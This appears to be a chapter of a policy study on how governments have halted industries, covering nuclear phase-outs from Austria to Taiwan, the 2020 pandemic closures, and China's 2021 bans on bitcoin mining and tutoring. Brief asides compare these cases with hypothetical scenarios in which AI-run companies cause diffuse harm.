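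## Countries that gave up nuclear power, 1978 to 2026

Most manufacturers that gave up CFCs switched to substitutes that did less damage to the ozone layer, but countries that gave up nuclear power often burned more coal or gas than they would have otherwise, and these fuels kill far more people. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, cites estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, gas 3 and nuclear power 0.03. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

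Governments have stopped nuclear power at different points in a plant's life. Austria finished a plant but never switched it on. Italy and Germany closed working plants early, and Taiwan let its reactors' licences expire instead of extending them. The United States kept its reactors running but made new ones so expensive that utilities stopped building them.

### Austria's unused reactor

Austria finished its only nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in the late 1970s. Protests had grown during construction, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum for 5 November 1978, expecting to win. He lost by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if voters rejected the plant, so some probably voted against him rather than the reactor. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the ban still stands.

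Abandoning the plant cost its owners billions of schillings but did not reduce the electricity supply, because the plant had never supplied any. Utilities built a coal-fired station at nearby Dürnrohr instead. In Critch's stories, people could also stop the AI-run companies early on without giving up anything essential, but few want to at that stage.

### How American reactors became too expensive

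The United States gets about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power. Yet American utilities have completed only two reactors that they started building after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Heninger calls this almost a de facto moratorium.

Local protesters blocked a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and campaigners later formed national organisations. They never defeated nuclear power in national politics, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes when plants were already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much.

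Heninger is unsure why the rules became so strict. The commission may have had no incentive to get plants built, or activists may have used the rules to slow the industry down. The first explanation fits a familiar problem with regulators, who take the blame for accidents but get no credit for cheap power or clean air. An official who licenses a reactor that later fails will face an inquiry, but one who delays a safe reactor for years probably won't, because the people who breathe more coal smoke as a result cannot tell that the delay harmed them.

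The engineer Jack Devanney, whose 2020 book the case study draws on, also blames the rule that radiation must be "as low as reasonably achievable". The rule sets no level at which a plant is safe enough, so regulators could reasonably ask for another safeguard whenever nuclear power became cheaper.

Regulation was one of several causes. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities were cancelling orders well before Three Mile Island. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that construction delays and cost overruns have repeatedly ended American nuclear revivals, and also lists unsolved safety and waste problems. Building costs rose in most other countries too. South Korea, the exception, builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so high costs are not inevitable. However, the comparison does not separate the effect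 of regulation from the effects of experience and management.

AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year, and up to 20,000 lives, if cheaper reactors generated a fifth of its electricity in place of coal. Coal's share had fallen to about a fifth by 2022, so the reactors would have to replace every remaining coal plant. If they replaced gas instead, they would save about 2,000 lives and hardly any money.

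American utilities had to satisfy the regulator before they could run a reactor, whereas the companies in Critch's version 1a operate freely until someone can prove that they cause harm.

### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the Italian votes

Italy voted on nuclear power in 1987, a year after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The referendum asked three technical questions, and the anti-nuclear side won between 70 and 80 per cent of the vote on each. Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors and claimed that leaving nuclear power had cost the country more than €50 billion. In 2011, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan.

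That second vote came three months after an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from the radiation, and estimates of later cancers range from none to a few hundred. Coal plants kill more people than that every year, but gradually and without making headlines.

Countries responded differently to nuclear accidents. France, which gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, kept them after both disasters. Italy could close its plants and buy electricity from neighbouring countries, much of it from French reactors, so Italians went on using nuclear power.

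### Germany decides twice

Germans had protested against reactors since the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country. In 1998 the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens, which had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement. They negotiated a phase-out with the utilities and made it law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Companies could transfer these allowances between plants, usually from older to newer ones. The last reactor was expected to close in about 2022.

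The utilities had reason to accept this because they were not building new reactors anyway, and the agreement let them run the existing ones for years without political interference.

Late in 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the operating lives of Germany's older reactors by eight years and its newer ones by fourteen. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. About 250,000 people joined protests around the country, and the Greens won control of the government of Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close eight of the seventeen reactors permanently and the other nine by fixed dates up to the end of 2022.

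Germany could act this quickly partly because Merkel returned to roughly the old timetable, which her own coalition had abandoned only months earlier. The industry was also unusually easy for the state to control, because four companies owned nearly all the reactors and nobody can run one in secret. The eight reactors made up only about 5 per cent of the country's generating capacity, and other plants could cover for them.

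Germany's last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas deliveries to the country, Chancellor Olaf Scholz kept them running through the winter, and they closed on 15 April 2023. In a 2015 survey, more than 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out. A poll for the broadcaster ARD in the week of the closures found that 59 per cent thought closing the reactors was a mistake.

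### What the utilities received

Three of the four utilities, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, challenged the 2011 law. On 6 December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament could speed up the phase-out. It held that the law was not an expropriation, because the state had not taken the plants for itself, and that the companies had no claim to the extra years granted in 2010. But the state did owe them for electricity that the 2002 law had allowed them to produce and the new deadlines left no time to produce. It also owed them for money they had invested in their plants between late October 2010 and mid-March 2011 because they trusted the extension.

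Germany's parliament passed a compensation law in 2018. Vattenfall, a company owned by the Swedish state, challenged the law, and the Constitutional Court found it inadequate in 2020. Vattenfall was also claiming more than €4 billion from Germany before an international arbitration tribunal. In March 2021 the government settled every case for about €2.43 billion.

| Company | Compensation agreed in 2021 (millions of euros) |
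|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 |
| RWE | 880 |
| EnBW | 80 |
| E.ON | 42.5 |

The settlement came to about half a per cent of federal spending that year, whereas Britain had paid slaveholders about 40 per cent of a year's spending. Most German owners had already earned income from their reactors for decades, and the court limited their claims to what earlier laws had promised. The utilities recovered more from a separate case in 2017, when the court struck down a tax on nuclear fuel that the government had introduced alongside the 2010 extension, and the state refunded more than €6 billion. In the same year the companies paid about €24 billion into a public fund, and the state took over responsibility for storing their waste.

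### Was the industry profitable?

Reactors are expensive to build and cheap to run. AI Impacts quotes estimates by the investment bank Lazard that electricity from a new American plant costs $129–198 per megawatt-hour, including construction, compared with $29 from an existing plant.

German reactors were among the cheaper ones to run. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) puts their running costs at about $10 per megawatt-hour, while the average wholesale price was $70.70 in 2010 and $41.80 in 2017. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time would therefore earn about $480 million a year above its running costs at the 2010 price and $250 million at the 2017 price. That money would also have to cover fixed costs such as staff, but it is still a large sum for a plant whose owners had often paid off its construction.

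By contrast, nobody had started building a new reactor in Germany since 1982, so the industry the government halted was profitable but no longer growing. Its owners had income to defend but no plans to expand, and they also sold electricity from coal and gas. After the closures, customers paid higher electricity prices, which raised most producers' profits, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

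### The cost of replacing German reactors

Jarvis and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the reactors closed between 2011 and 2017 had kept running. They collected hourly data on electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and power plant output, from which a machine-learning program learned when each plant tends to run. The program then predicted each plant's hourly output with and without the phase-out, and the difference is the estimated effect of the closures.

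Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The researchers estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion came from some 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. That values each death at about $8 million. Most of the rest was extra operating costs and climate damage. Avoiding accidents and nuclear waste was worth only about $0.2 billion a year in the comparison AI Impacts reports.

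The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis and colleagues, 2022), lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. It used data up to 2019, as one of the researchers explains in emLab's *Out of phase*. Air pollution still accounted for most of the cost.

Defenders of the phase-out reply that Germany replaced its reactors with wind and solar power. The working paper's figures partly support them. Coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity more than doubled and net exports rose almost tenfold. The researchers claim that coal burning would have fallen over the period if the reactors had stayed open, not that it rose.

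The study's cost estimate is based on the same amount of wind and solar power with and without the closures. But leaving nuclear power may have strengthened political support for renewables. If Germany would otherwise have built fewer wind and solar farms, the study overstates the cost. How people value a small chance of a very large accident is also open to argument, since there have been too few accidents to give a reliable rate.

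Even so, the lowest published estimate of the losses is many times the estimated benefit. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also finds that the shutdowns led to avoidable carbon emissions. Germany probably lost more than it gained by closing its reactors before its coal plants, though nobody can say exactly how much more.

The public reacted to the harm it could see. A meltdown happens at a known time and place, but nobody can identify which 1,100 people died because of the closures. The damage in Christiano's stories is more like that of coal smoke than of a meltdown, because it is spread out and hard to trace.

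### Belgium changes its mind

Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close all seven of its reactors. Parliament had already given three of them ten more years when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The government then began negotiating with Engie, the French company that owned the plants, to keep the two newest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, open until 2035. Under the deal, the state took a half share in both reactors and accepted responsibility for Engie's nuclear waste in return for €15 billion.

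In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the 2003 phase-out law by a large majority. But a reactor needs new safety studies, and often new equipment, before it can run for longer. Two more reactors closed later that year, which left two of the seven in operation.

Belgium's government now wants to buy all seven reactors and take over their staff and the duty to dismantle them. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that the two sides still disagree, mainly about the price, and have moved their deadline to 12 December 2026. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has drafted laws that would let the state force a sale and set the compensation itself, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants*.

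High electricity prices have made Belgium's remaining reactors valuable. The state guarantees them just over €90 per megawatt-hour, paying the difference when the market price is lower and collecting it when the price is higher. Wholesale prices averaged €174 in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal*. The article also mentions warnings about the cost of waste and dismantling, since only two reactors, or possibly three, could run for longer.

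### Italy writes a new law

Italy's Senate gave final approval to a nuclear law on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The law only sets principles, and the government has twelve months to write detailed rules, as Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains. The law authorises no reactors and chooses no sites.

Italy's government hopes to use small modular reactors, which would be built in sections in factories. Supporters say these could be safer and quicker to build, but the designs are largely unproven. Italy also has no permanent store for the waste from its old plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

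Italian opinion has moved towards nuclear power since 2011, though by less than the vote in parliament might suggest. One poll in June 2026 found 55 per cent support for new-generation plants, highest among younger people, who do not remember Chernobyl. Reuters' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni’s plan to restart nuclear power* reports another poll, which found 51 per cent in favour of restarting nuclear power. Most people in that poll opposed a plant near their own home, so a government that wants to build will have to find a town that accepts a reactor.

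### Japan restarts slowly

Japan never passed a law to give up nuclear power. After Fukushima its reactors went offline one by one, and by May 2012 none was running, for the first time in 42 years. One plant restarted that July but stopped again in 2013, and the country then went almost two years without nuclear power. Restarts under stricter safety standards began in August 2015.

Jarvis and colleagues cite research by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, who found that the shutdown raised electricity prices. The higher prices led people to use less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather.

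By January 2026 operators in Japan had restarted 15 of the 54 reactors the country had before the Fukushima accident. That month TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first since the disaster. In 2025 the government dropped its promise to minimise dependence on nuclear power, and in July 2026 it announced plans to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.

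Public trust is still fragile. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) reports that Chubu Electric Power falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. In September 2026 the company's president and chairman resigned, and it withdrew its application to restart two reactors there. Waste storage is a more basic limit. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the spent-fuel pools at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and two other plants will be full within five years, and Japan has no permanent site for the waste.

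### Taiwan closes its last reactor and votes to return

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986. When it took office in 2016, it decided to close each of the island's six reactors when the reactor's 40-year licence expired. Voters removed the 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power from the law in a 2018 referendum, but the government continued with the closures. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed in May 2025, days after the opposition used its majority in the legislature to allow reactors to run for 60 years.

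Taiwan's government had planned to get 20 per cent of its electricity from renewables by 2025, but it reached 13.1 per cent. Gas supplied 47.8 per cent and coal 35.4 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026). Taiwan imports its gas by ship, and about a third of it came from Qatar, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán busca recuperar la energía nuclear ante auge de la IA* (2026). An American war game suggested that a Chinese blockade would exhaust the island's gas reserves in ten days.

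War in the Middle East then made the gas much more expensive. Liu (2026) reports in *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* that by the end of August 2026 the state utility, Taipower, had spent over NT$70 billion (about US$2.15 billion) more on gas than it would have at prewar prices. Business groups asked for a faster nuclear restart.

Voters had already considered one in August 2025. About 74 per cent were in favour, but it failed because the yes votes fell short of a quarter of the electorate (Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung seeks full safeguards before Maanshan nuclear plant restart* (2026)). On 28 November 2026 they voted on a broader proposal to abandon the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. It passed with 7.4 million votes, about 62 per cent in favour, on a much higher turnout. Opponents who had stayed at home in 2025, when a low turnout could defeat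 the proposal, probably voted in 2026.

Restarting a reactor after the vote still requires technical assessments and the regulator's approval, and the cabinet responded to the result by promising to speed up renewables (World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026)). But President Lai Ching-te, whose party closed the plants, had already changed course. Taipower submitted a restart plan for Maanshan in March, and the regulator finished reviewing it in September (World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026)). The economics minister expects the plant to reopen in 2028 at the earliest.

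### How long the halts lasted

| Country | How the halt came about | What reversed it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum, 1978 | Nothing | Ban still in force |
| Italy | Referendum, 1987 | Law of September 2026 | No reactors, none authorised |
| Japan | Reactors went offline after the 2011 accident | Restarts, mainly from 2015 | 15 reactors restarted |
| Belgium | Law of 2003 | Repeal in May 2025 | Two of seven reactors in operation |
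| Taiwan | Government policy of 2016 | Change of policy and referendum, 2025–26 | No reactors running, restart planned |

The governments that changed course gave similar reasons. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the war in the Middle East made imported fuel expensive and unreliable. Climate targets made coal and gas harder to defend. Governments also expect electricity demand to rise, partly because of data centres for AI, and Taiwan has a large semiconductor industry to supply. These reasons applied even if people had not come to see reactors as safer, although new designs and fading memories of the accidents probably helped.

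The substitutes explain much of the timing. Replacing reactors with imported gas looked affordable while gas was cheap, but then a war raised the cost. Phasing out CFCs did not run into this problem, because their replacements did not become scarce a few years later. A halt that leaves people dependent on an unreliable substitute can lose support quickly, even if the original danger has not changed.

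Governments can reverse a phase-out more easily than they can restore the industry. Japan had kept many of its reactors in working order, so it could restart some of them within a few years. Taiwan hopes to do the same at its Maanshan and Kuosheng plants. But Taipower has ruled out restarting its oldest plant, Jinshan, whose reactors it retired in 2018 and 2019, because the equipment has deteriorated too far. German operators have been dismantling their last reactors since closing them. Italy shut its plants more than three decades ago and has to start again with new designs.

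## Industries closed within weeks: the pandemic of 2020 and China's bans of 2021

Germany took twelve years after the Fukushima accident to close its last reactor, but in March 2020 Italy gave nearly half of its companies three days to stop work. Most American states ordered closures within weeks. In 2021, China's government ended open bitcoin mining in about two months and banned profits from school tutoring with a single document. Governments intended the pandemic closures, unlike China's bans, to be temporary.

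### Italy's decree of 22 March 2020

Italy had Europe's first large outbreak of Covid-19, and by mid-March it had closed restaurants and most shops. On 22 March Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte extended the closures to industry. His decree suspended all industrial and commercial production except in the trades on an attached list (Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2020). Companies had until 25 March to wind down and ship their stock. The order was due to expire on 3 April, but Conte extended it.

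The list named what could stay open, so officials did not have to describe every business they wanted to close. It included farming, food, chemicals, paper, medicines, energy, water, transport, post, telecommunications and coffin making.

Companies off the list could also keep working in several ways. Anyone who could work remotely was allowed to. A supplier to a listed industry could stay open if it notified the prefect, the government's representative in the province, and named its customers. It could then operate unless the prefect stopped it. The same applied to plants where a shutdown would cause serious damage or risk an accident. Aerospace and defence companies needed the prefect's permission first.

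Istat, Italy's national statistics institute, estimated in *Covid 2* (2020) that 51.2 per cent of firms in industry and services could still operate. About 7.8 million people, a third of Italy's workers, worked in the suspended sectors, whose firms accounted for 65 per cent of exports. After the government relaxed the rules slightly on 10 April, Istat estimated in *Affare assegnato sulle iniziative di sostegno ai comparti dell'industria* (2020) that 2.1 million firms were suspended, without allowing for exemptions or remote work.

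Istat's *Situazione e prospettive delle imprese nell'emergenza sanitaria Covid-19* (2020) reports what firms did, based on a May survey of about 90,000 firms with at least three workers.

| What the firm did | Share of firms (%) | Share of workers (%) | Share of turnover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed open throughout | 32.5 | 48.3 | 60.9 |
| Closed, then reopened before 4 May | 22.5 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
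| Stayed closed until 4 May | 45.0 | 27.5 | 18.0 |

Italy halted a large share of its companies but a much smaller share of its economy, because the firms that stayed closed were mostly small. Nearly half of firms with three to nine workers did not reopen before May, compared with 14.5 per cent of firms with 250 or more. Among makers of capital goods such as cars and machinery, 40 per cent reopened early after asking for an exemption.

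### The American list of essential work

The United States had no national closure. According to *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*, California ordered the first statewide lockdown on 19 March and nearly all other states followed within two or three weeks. Utah's was voluntary, and Arkansas never had one.

On the day California acted, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a list of essential work (CISA, *Identifying Critical Infrastructure During COVID-19*, 2020). Its director, Christopher Krebs, called the list advisory and let states add or remove categories (*Advisory Memorandum on Identification of Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers During COVID-19 Response*, 2020). His staff deliberately made the list broad, and by May it covered food shops, slaughterhouses, energy, logistics, gun makers and shooting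 ranges.

It also covered the people who ran data centres and industrial control systems, on the grounds that most of the economy relies on technology. Officials could apply the same reasoning to AI-run companies.

### Meat plants that stayed open

Slaughterhouses were among the most dangerous workplaces on the list, because people there work close together indoors. On 24 March 2020, health officials in South Dakota learned of the first case at one meat plant. *COVID-19 Outbreak Among Employees at a Meat Processing Facility* (Steinberg, Kennedy and colleagues, 2020) reports 369 cases by 11 April. The plant began to close the next day. About a quarter of the workforce, 929 employees, had tested positive by 25 April.

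Two days later John Tyson, chairman of the meat company Tyson Foods, published full-page newspaper advertisements warning that "the food supply chain is breaking". The figures in *Necropolitical Governance and State-Corporate Harms* suggest a smaller danger. Sixteen of more than 900 plants had closed temporarily, and pork production was 10 per cent lower than a year earlier.

President Trump signed an order on 28 April to keep the plants running, with the stated aim of maintaining Americans' supply of protein (White House, *Executive Order on Delegating Authority Under the DPA*, 2020). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies. It authorised the agriculture secretary to take "all appropriate action" to keep plants running in line with federal health guidance, according to AIHA (2020), an association of workplace health specialists.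 Labour groups criticised the order and the guidance.

The order also prevented state and local health departments from regulating the plants, according to *Immigrant workers in the meat industry during COVID-19*. The paper adds that congressional hearings in 2022 found evidence of influence peddling by the large meat companies, which wanted protection from liability for workers' deaths.

By 11 September 2020, at least 39,000 cases had been linked to American meat plants and 184 deaths had been reported among their workers, according to *COVID-19 Effects on Livestock Production*. Longer closures would have prevented some of these cases and deaths, but nobody can say how many, because workers also caught the virus outside the plants. The episode shows that a government that is closing other businesses may use its emergency powers to keep an industry open if the industry's owners can present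 it as essential.

### Orders and fear

The closures of 2020 are weaker evidence that governments can stop an industry if people were already staying away from shops and restaurants. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the effect of government orders from that of people's own choices in the United States. They used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count customers' visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries between March and mid-May.

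Visits to businesses fell by about 60 per cent. Officials tended to issue stay-at-home orders where the virus was spreading, and the virus also frightened customers. A simple comparison of places with and without orders, which suggested that the orders had cut visits by about half, therefore included the effect of that fear. To separate the two, the economists compared businesses under different rules within the same commuting zone, the area within which people travel to work. Illinois issued its order on 20 March, for example, while neighbouring Wisconsin waited until the following week. In a cluster of towns on the Mississippi, the Illinois side had an order and the Iowa side never did.

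Within these zones, an order reduced visits by only about 7 per cent, roughly a tenth of the total fall. The estimate was almost the same whether the neighbouring area acted later or never. Customers had begun to stay away before most orders took effect. They avoided shops more where more people had died, and they switched from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade. When some places lifted their orders, visits rose by about 5 per cent.

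The method counts visits rather than spending, and it excludes factories, which were a large part of what Italy closed. It may also understate the effect of orders, because an order might have frightened people on the other side of the border too. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing* notes that households may treat a lockdown as a signal of how serious an outbreak is. Goolsbee and Syverson mention a study by Gupta and colleagues that attributed 60 per cent of the fall in employment to state policies, but they point out that jobs may have started disappearing before those policies began.

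Other evidence still supports a large role for fear. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* reviews several American studies, most of which found that binding measures made little difference. In Istat's survey, Italian firms blamed lost turnover on falling demand slightly more often than on closure, although demand may have fallen partly because closed firms stopped buying from others.

In Chicago Booth's *Algorithms and AI Can Make Hiring More Diverse*, Syverson argues that people take precautions only as far as it benefits them, and don't fully account for the risk of infecting others. A government can therefore have good reason to impose a lockdown that restricts contact more than people would choose to.

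Frightened customers caused much of the halt in 2020 by staying away. The DAOs in Critch's story of AI catastrophe appear beneficial, so their customers would have no reason to stay away, and a government would have to enforce a halt against people who still wanted the goods.

### Paying people not to work

Small businesses could not have survived a long closure without help. *The impact of COVID-19 on small business outcomes and expectations* (Bartik, Bertrand and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of more than 5,800 American small businesses, conducted between 28 March and 4 April, before federal aid reached them. The owners were volunteers from an online business network, so they may not have been typical, although their firms were similar in size to those in the national census.

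Of the firms surveyed, 43 per cent had closed temporarily. On average, the surveyed firms had cut their active workforce by 39 per cent since January. Most firms offering personal services had closed, compared with about a fifth of professional firms, whose staff could more easily work from home. Owners mainly blamed lower demand and concern for employees' health. Among firms with monthly expenses above $10,000, the median firm had enough cash for about two weeks.

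Output fell more than in any peacetime recession since the 1930s. In the second quarter of 2020, American output was about 9 per cent below its level at the end of 2019, and Italian output was about 18 per cent lower than a year earlier.

Governments replaced much of the lost income. Italy has a scheme that pays most of an employee's wage, up to a ceiling, when the employer temporarily has no work. In Istat's survey, 70.2 per cent of firms used this or a similar scheme. Some probably didn't need it, since Banca d'Italia found that even in sectors where output or turnover had not fallen, about 20 per cent of manufacturing firms and 30 per cent of service firms used it.

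The US Congress passed a relief law of about $2.2 trillion at the end of March, roughly half of federal spending in 2019. It added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July and lent money to small businesses, which did not have to repay it if they spent most of it on wages. More than 70 per cent of Bartik's respondents expected to use a programme like this, though many worried about paperwork. Most of those who were offered a hypothetical ordinary loan instead would still have taken it. For firms with two weeks of cash, getting money quickly probably mattered more than whether they had to repay it.

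Britain's payment to slaveholders had taken a similar share of a year's budget, but it ended slavery in the colonies for good. The American money supported people for some months, and Congress had to add more later.

### Why the closures ended

Italy let most industry and construction reopen on 4 May 2020, six weeks after Conte's decree. Only 1.2 per cent of the firms in Istat's survey did not expect to resume work. Several American states had started lifting their orders in late April.

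Infections in Italy had fallen by then, but the economic cost of staying closed was rising. In Istat's simulation, lost consumer spending reduced the year's output by 1.9 per cent if closures lasted until the end of April, and by 4.5 per cent if they lasted until the end of June. In Bartik's survey, 72 per cent of owners expected to be open in December if the crisis lasted one month, but only 47 per cent did if it lasted four months. Many firms never reopen if a temporary closure lasts long enough. Governments closed some businesses again when infections rose in the autumn, and vaccines later gave them another way to protect people.

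In May 2020 Wisconsin's Supreme Court voted four to three to strike down the state's extended stay-at-home order, and some bars opened that evening. In October Michigan's highest court struck down the 1945 law that the governor had used for many of her orders. Voters in Pennsylvania amended their constitution in May 2021 so that a governor's emergency declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. By September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News.

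The US Supreme Court ruled in January 2022 that the federal workplace safety agency could not require large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested. The majority held that Congress had given the agency power over dangers at work, not over public health in general.

Spain's Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the government had used the wrong emergency procedure to confine people to their homes, but Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the system of prime ministerial decrees later that year.

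American governors therefore have less power to close businesses quickly than they had in 2020. These changes mostly limit executive orders, and a legislature can still ban an industry by ordinary law. But that takes longer, and the pandemic closures were unusual because they happened so fast.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. In a process called mining, computers around the world compete to add the next block of transactions to its record by guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle. The winner receives new coins. Miners' main running cost is electricity. Most use machines that can only mine, but these machines can run anywhere with power and an internet connection.

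For years China did most of the world's bitcoin mining, using cheap coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and cheap hydropower in Sichuan. On 21 May 2021 a committee led by Vice-Premier Liu He announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. Provinces then ordered mines to close. Officials in Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 named projects by 20 June. A large mine uses too much power to hide from its supplier, so officials could enforce the closures through the electricity supply. In September the central government banned all cryptocurrency transactions, citing financial risks, and ordered the remaining mines to close, partly to save energy.

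The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, estimates where mining takes place. Miners usually join pools that share winnings, and several pools gave the centre the internet addresses of their members' machines.

| Month | China's share of mining (%) | United States (%) | Kazakhstan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76 | 4 | 1 |
| April 2021 | 46 | 17 | 8 |
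| August 2021 | 0 | 35 | 18 |
| January 2022 | 21 | 38 | 13 |

China's share of the world's mining power was already falling before the ban, and the recorded share dropped to zero in July and August. Total mining power fell by more than a third in June, so most Chinese machines did switch off. But in September China's share jumped back to 22 per cent, and nobody can rebuild that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers concluded that many miners had probably kept working in secret, disguising their location through foreign servers, and then become less careful, so the zero is probably wrong.

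Many owners shipped their machines abroad, especially to the United States and Kazakhstan, and Bitcoin's design gave them an extra incentive to do so. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that miners keep adding a block roughly every ten minutes. In early July 2021 it made the puzzle about 28 per cent easier, the largest reduction in its history, so every machine still running earned more coins. China's ban raised the profits of miners elsewhere, much as Britain's withdrawal from the slave trade helped sugar growers in Cuba and Brazil. By the end of the year, total mining power had returned to about its earlier level.

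Kazakhstan soon had trouble supplying the newcomers with electricity and began rationing their power, and some moved again.

Mining later grew again inside China. In November 2025 Reuters cited estimates from Hashrate Index, an industry data service, that China had about 14 per cent of the world's mining power, the third-largest share. Miners in Xinjiang told reporters they were using surplus electricity that could not easily reach other provinces. Weeks later, people in the industry described new inspections and shutdowns there. In February 2026 the central bank and other agencies repeated the ban, evidently believing that the first one had not fully worked.

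The ban still achieved much of what China's government wanted. It removed large, openly run mines and most public trading, but it barely reduced mining worldwide.

### China's ban on profits from tutoring

China's tutoring companies were far more visible to ordinary families. Chinese pupils compete for university places through a national examination, and the Chinese Society of Education estimated that more than three-quarters of pupils had tutoring in 2016. Parents complained about the cost, and the government feared that it discouraged people from having children.

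On 24 July 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, published rules on tutoring for pupils in the nine years of compulsory schooling. Companies tutoring them in school subjects had to become non-profit organisations. They could not raise money on the stock market, take foreign investment, or teach these subjects at weekends or during school holidays. Local governments would set their fees and stop licensing new firms.

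Investors had seen leaked versions a day earlier. On 23 July TAL Education lost 71 per cent of its value in New York, Gaotu 63 per cent and New Oriental 54 per cent. The government did not compensate the shareholders. New Oriental's founder, Yu Minhong, later reported that the company had dismissed 60,000 workers in 2021 and spent nearly 20 billion yuan, about $3 billion, on refunds, severance pay and ending its leases. The company then started selling farm produce through live video.

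By 2022 the number of centres teaching school subjects in person had fallen from about 124,000 to fewer than 5,000, according to the Ministry of Education. Some centres had switched to art, sport or other permitted subjects, so the drop overstates the number of businesses that closed.

The government offered a partial substitute by telling schools to run activities and homework sessions after lessons. But it kept the university entrance examination, so parents had as much reason as before to want an advantage for their children. In September 2021 the ministry was already warning against disguised lessons, in which tutors posed as housekeepers or parents pooled money to hire a teacher. Reporters found parents paying more for one-to-one lessons than they had previously paid for classes. In 2023 the ministry introduced fines of up to 100,000 yuan for unlicensed tutoring.

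Nobody has a reliable count of illegal lessons. The warnings and fines show that officials considered them a continuing problem, and interviews with parents show that some families still found tutors. Higher prices probably excluded poorer families first, the opposite of what the government intended.

Enforcement later softened, though the 2021 rules were not repealed. Reuters reported in 2024 that officials were quietly letting the tutoring industry grow again while young people struggled to find work. The research firm Plenum counted 11.4 per cent more active licences for tutoring centres in June than in January.

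### Temporary closures and permanent bans

In 2020, Italy and the United States closed businesses that nobody wanted to abolish. Governments paid many of the people affected, and owners expected to reopen, so most had little reason to resist for the first few weeks. This arrangement also made the closures expensive and gave everyone a reason to end them. A government that wanted to stop AI-run companies permanently could not promise that they would reopen, or that emergency pay would continue indefinitely.

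China's government offered tutoring companies and miners almost no compensation, and they had few ways to object. German utilities had challenged the closure of their nuclear plants in an independent court and won compensation, and British slaveholders had allies in Parliament. Chinese tutoring companies announced within a day or so that they would comply. People undermined the bans privately, by hiding mining machines or hiring tutors, as American drinkers had undermined Prohibition.

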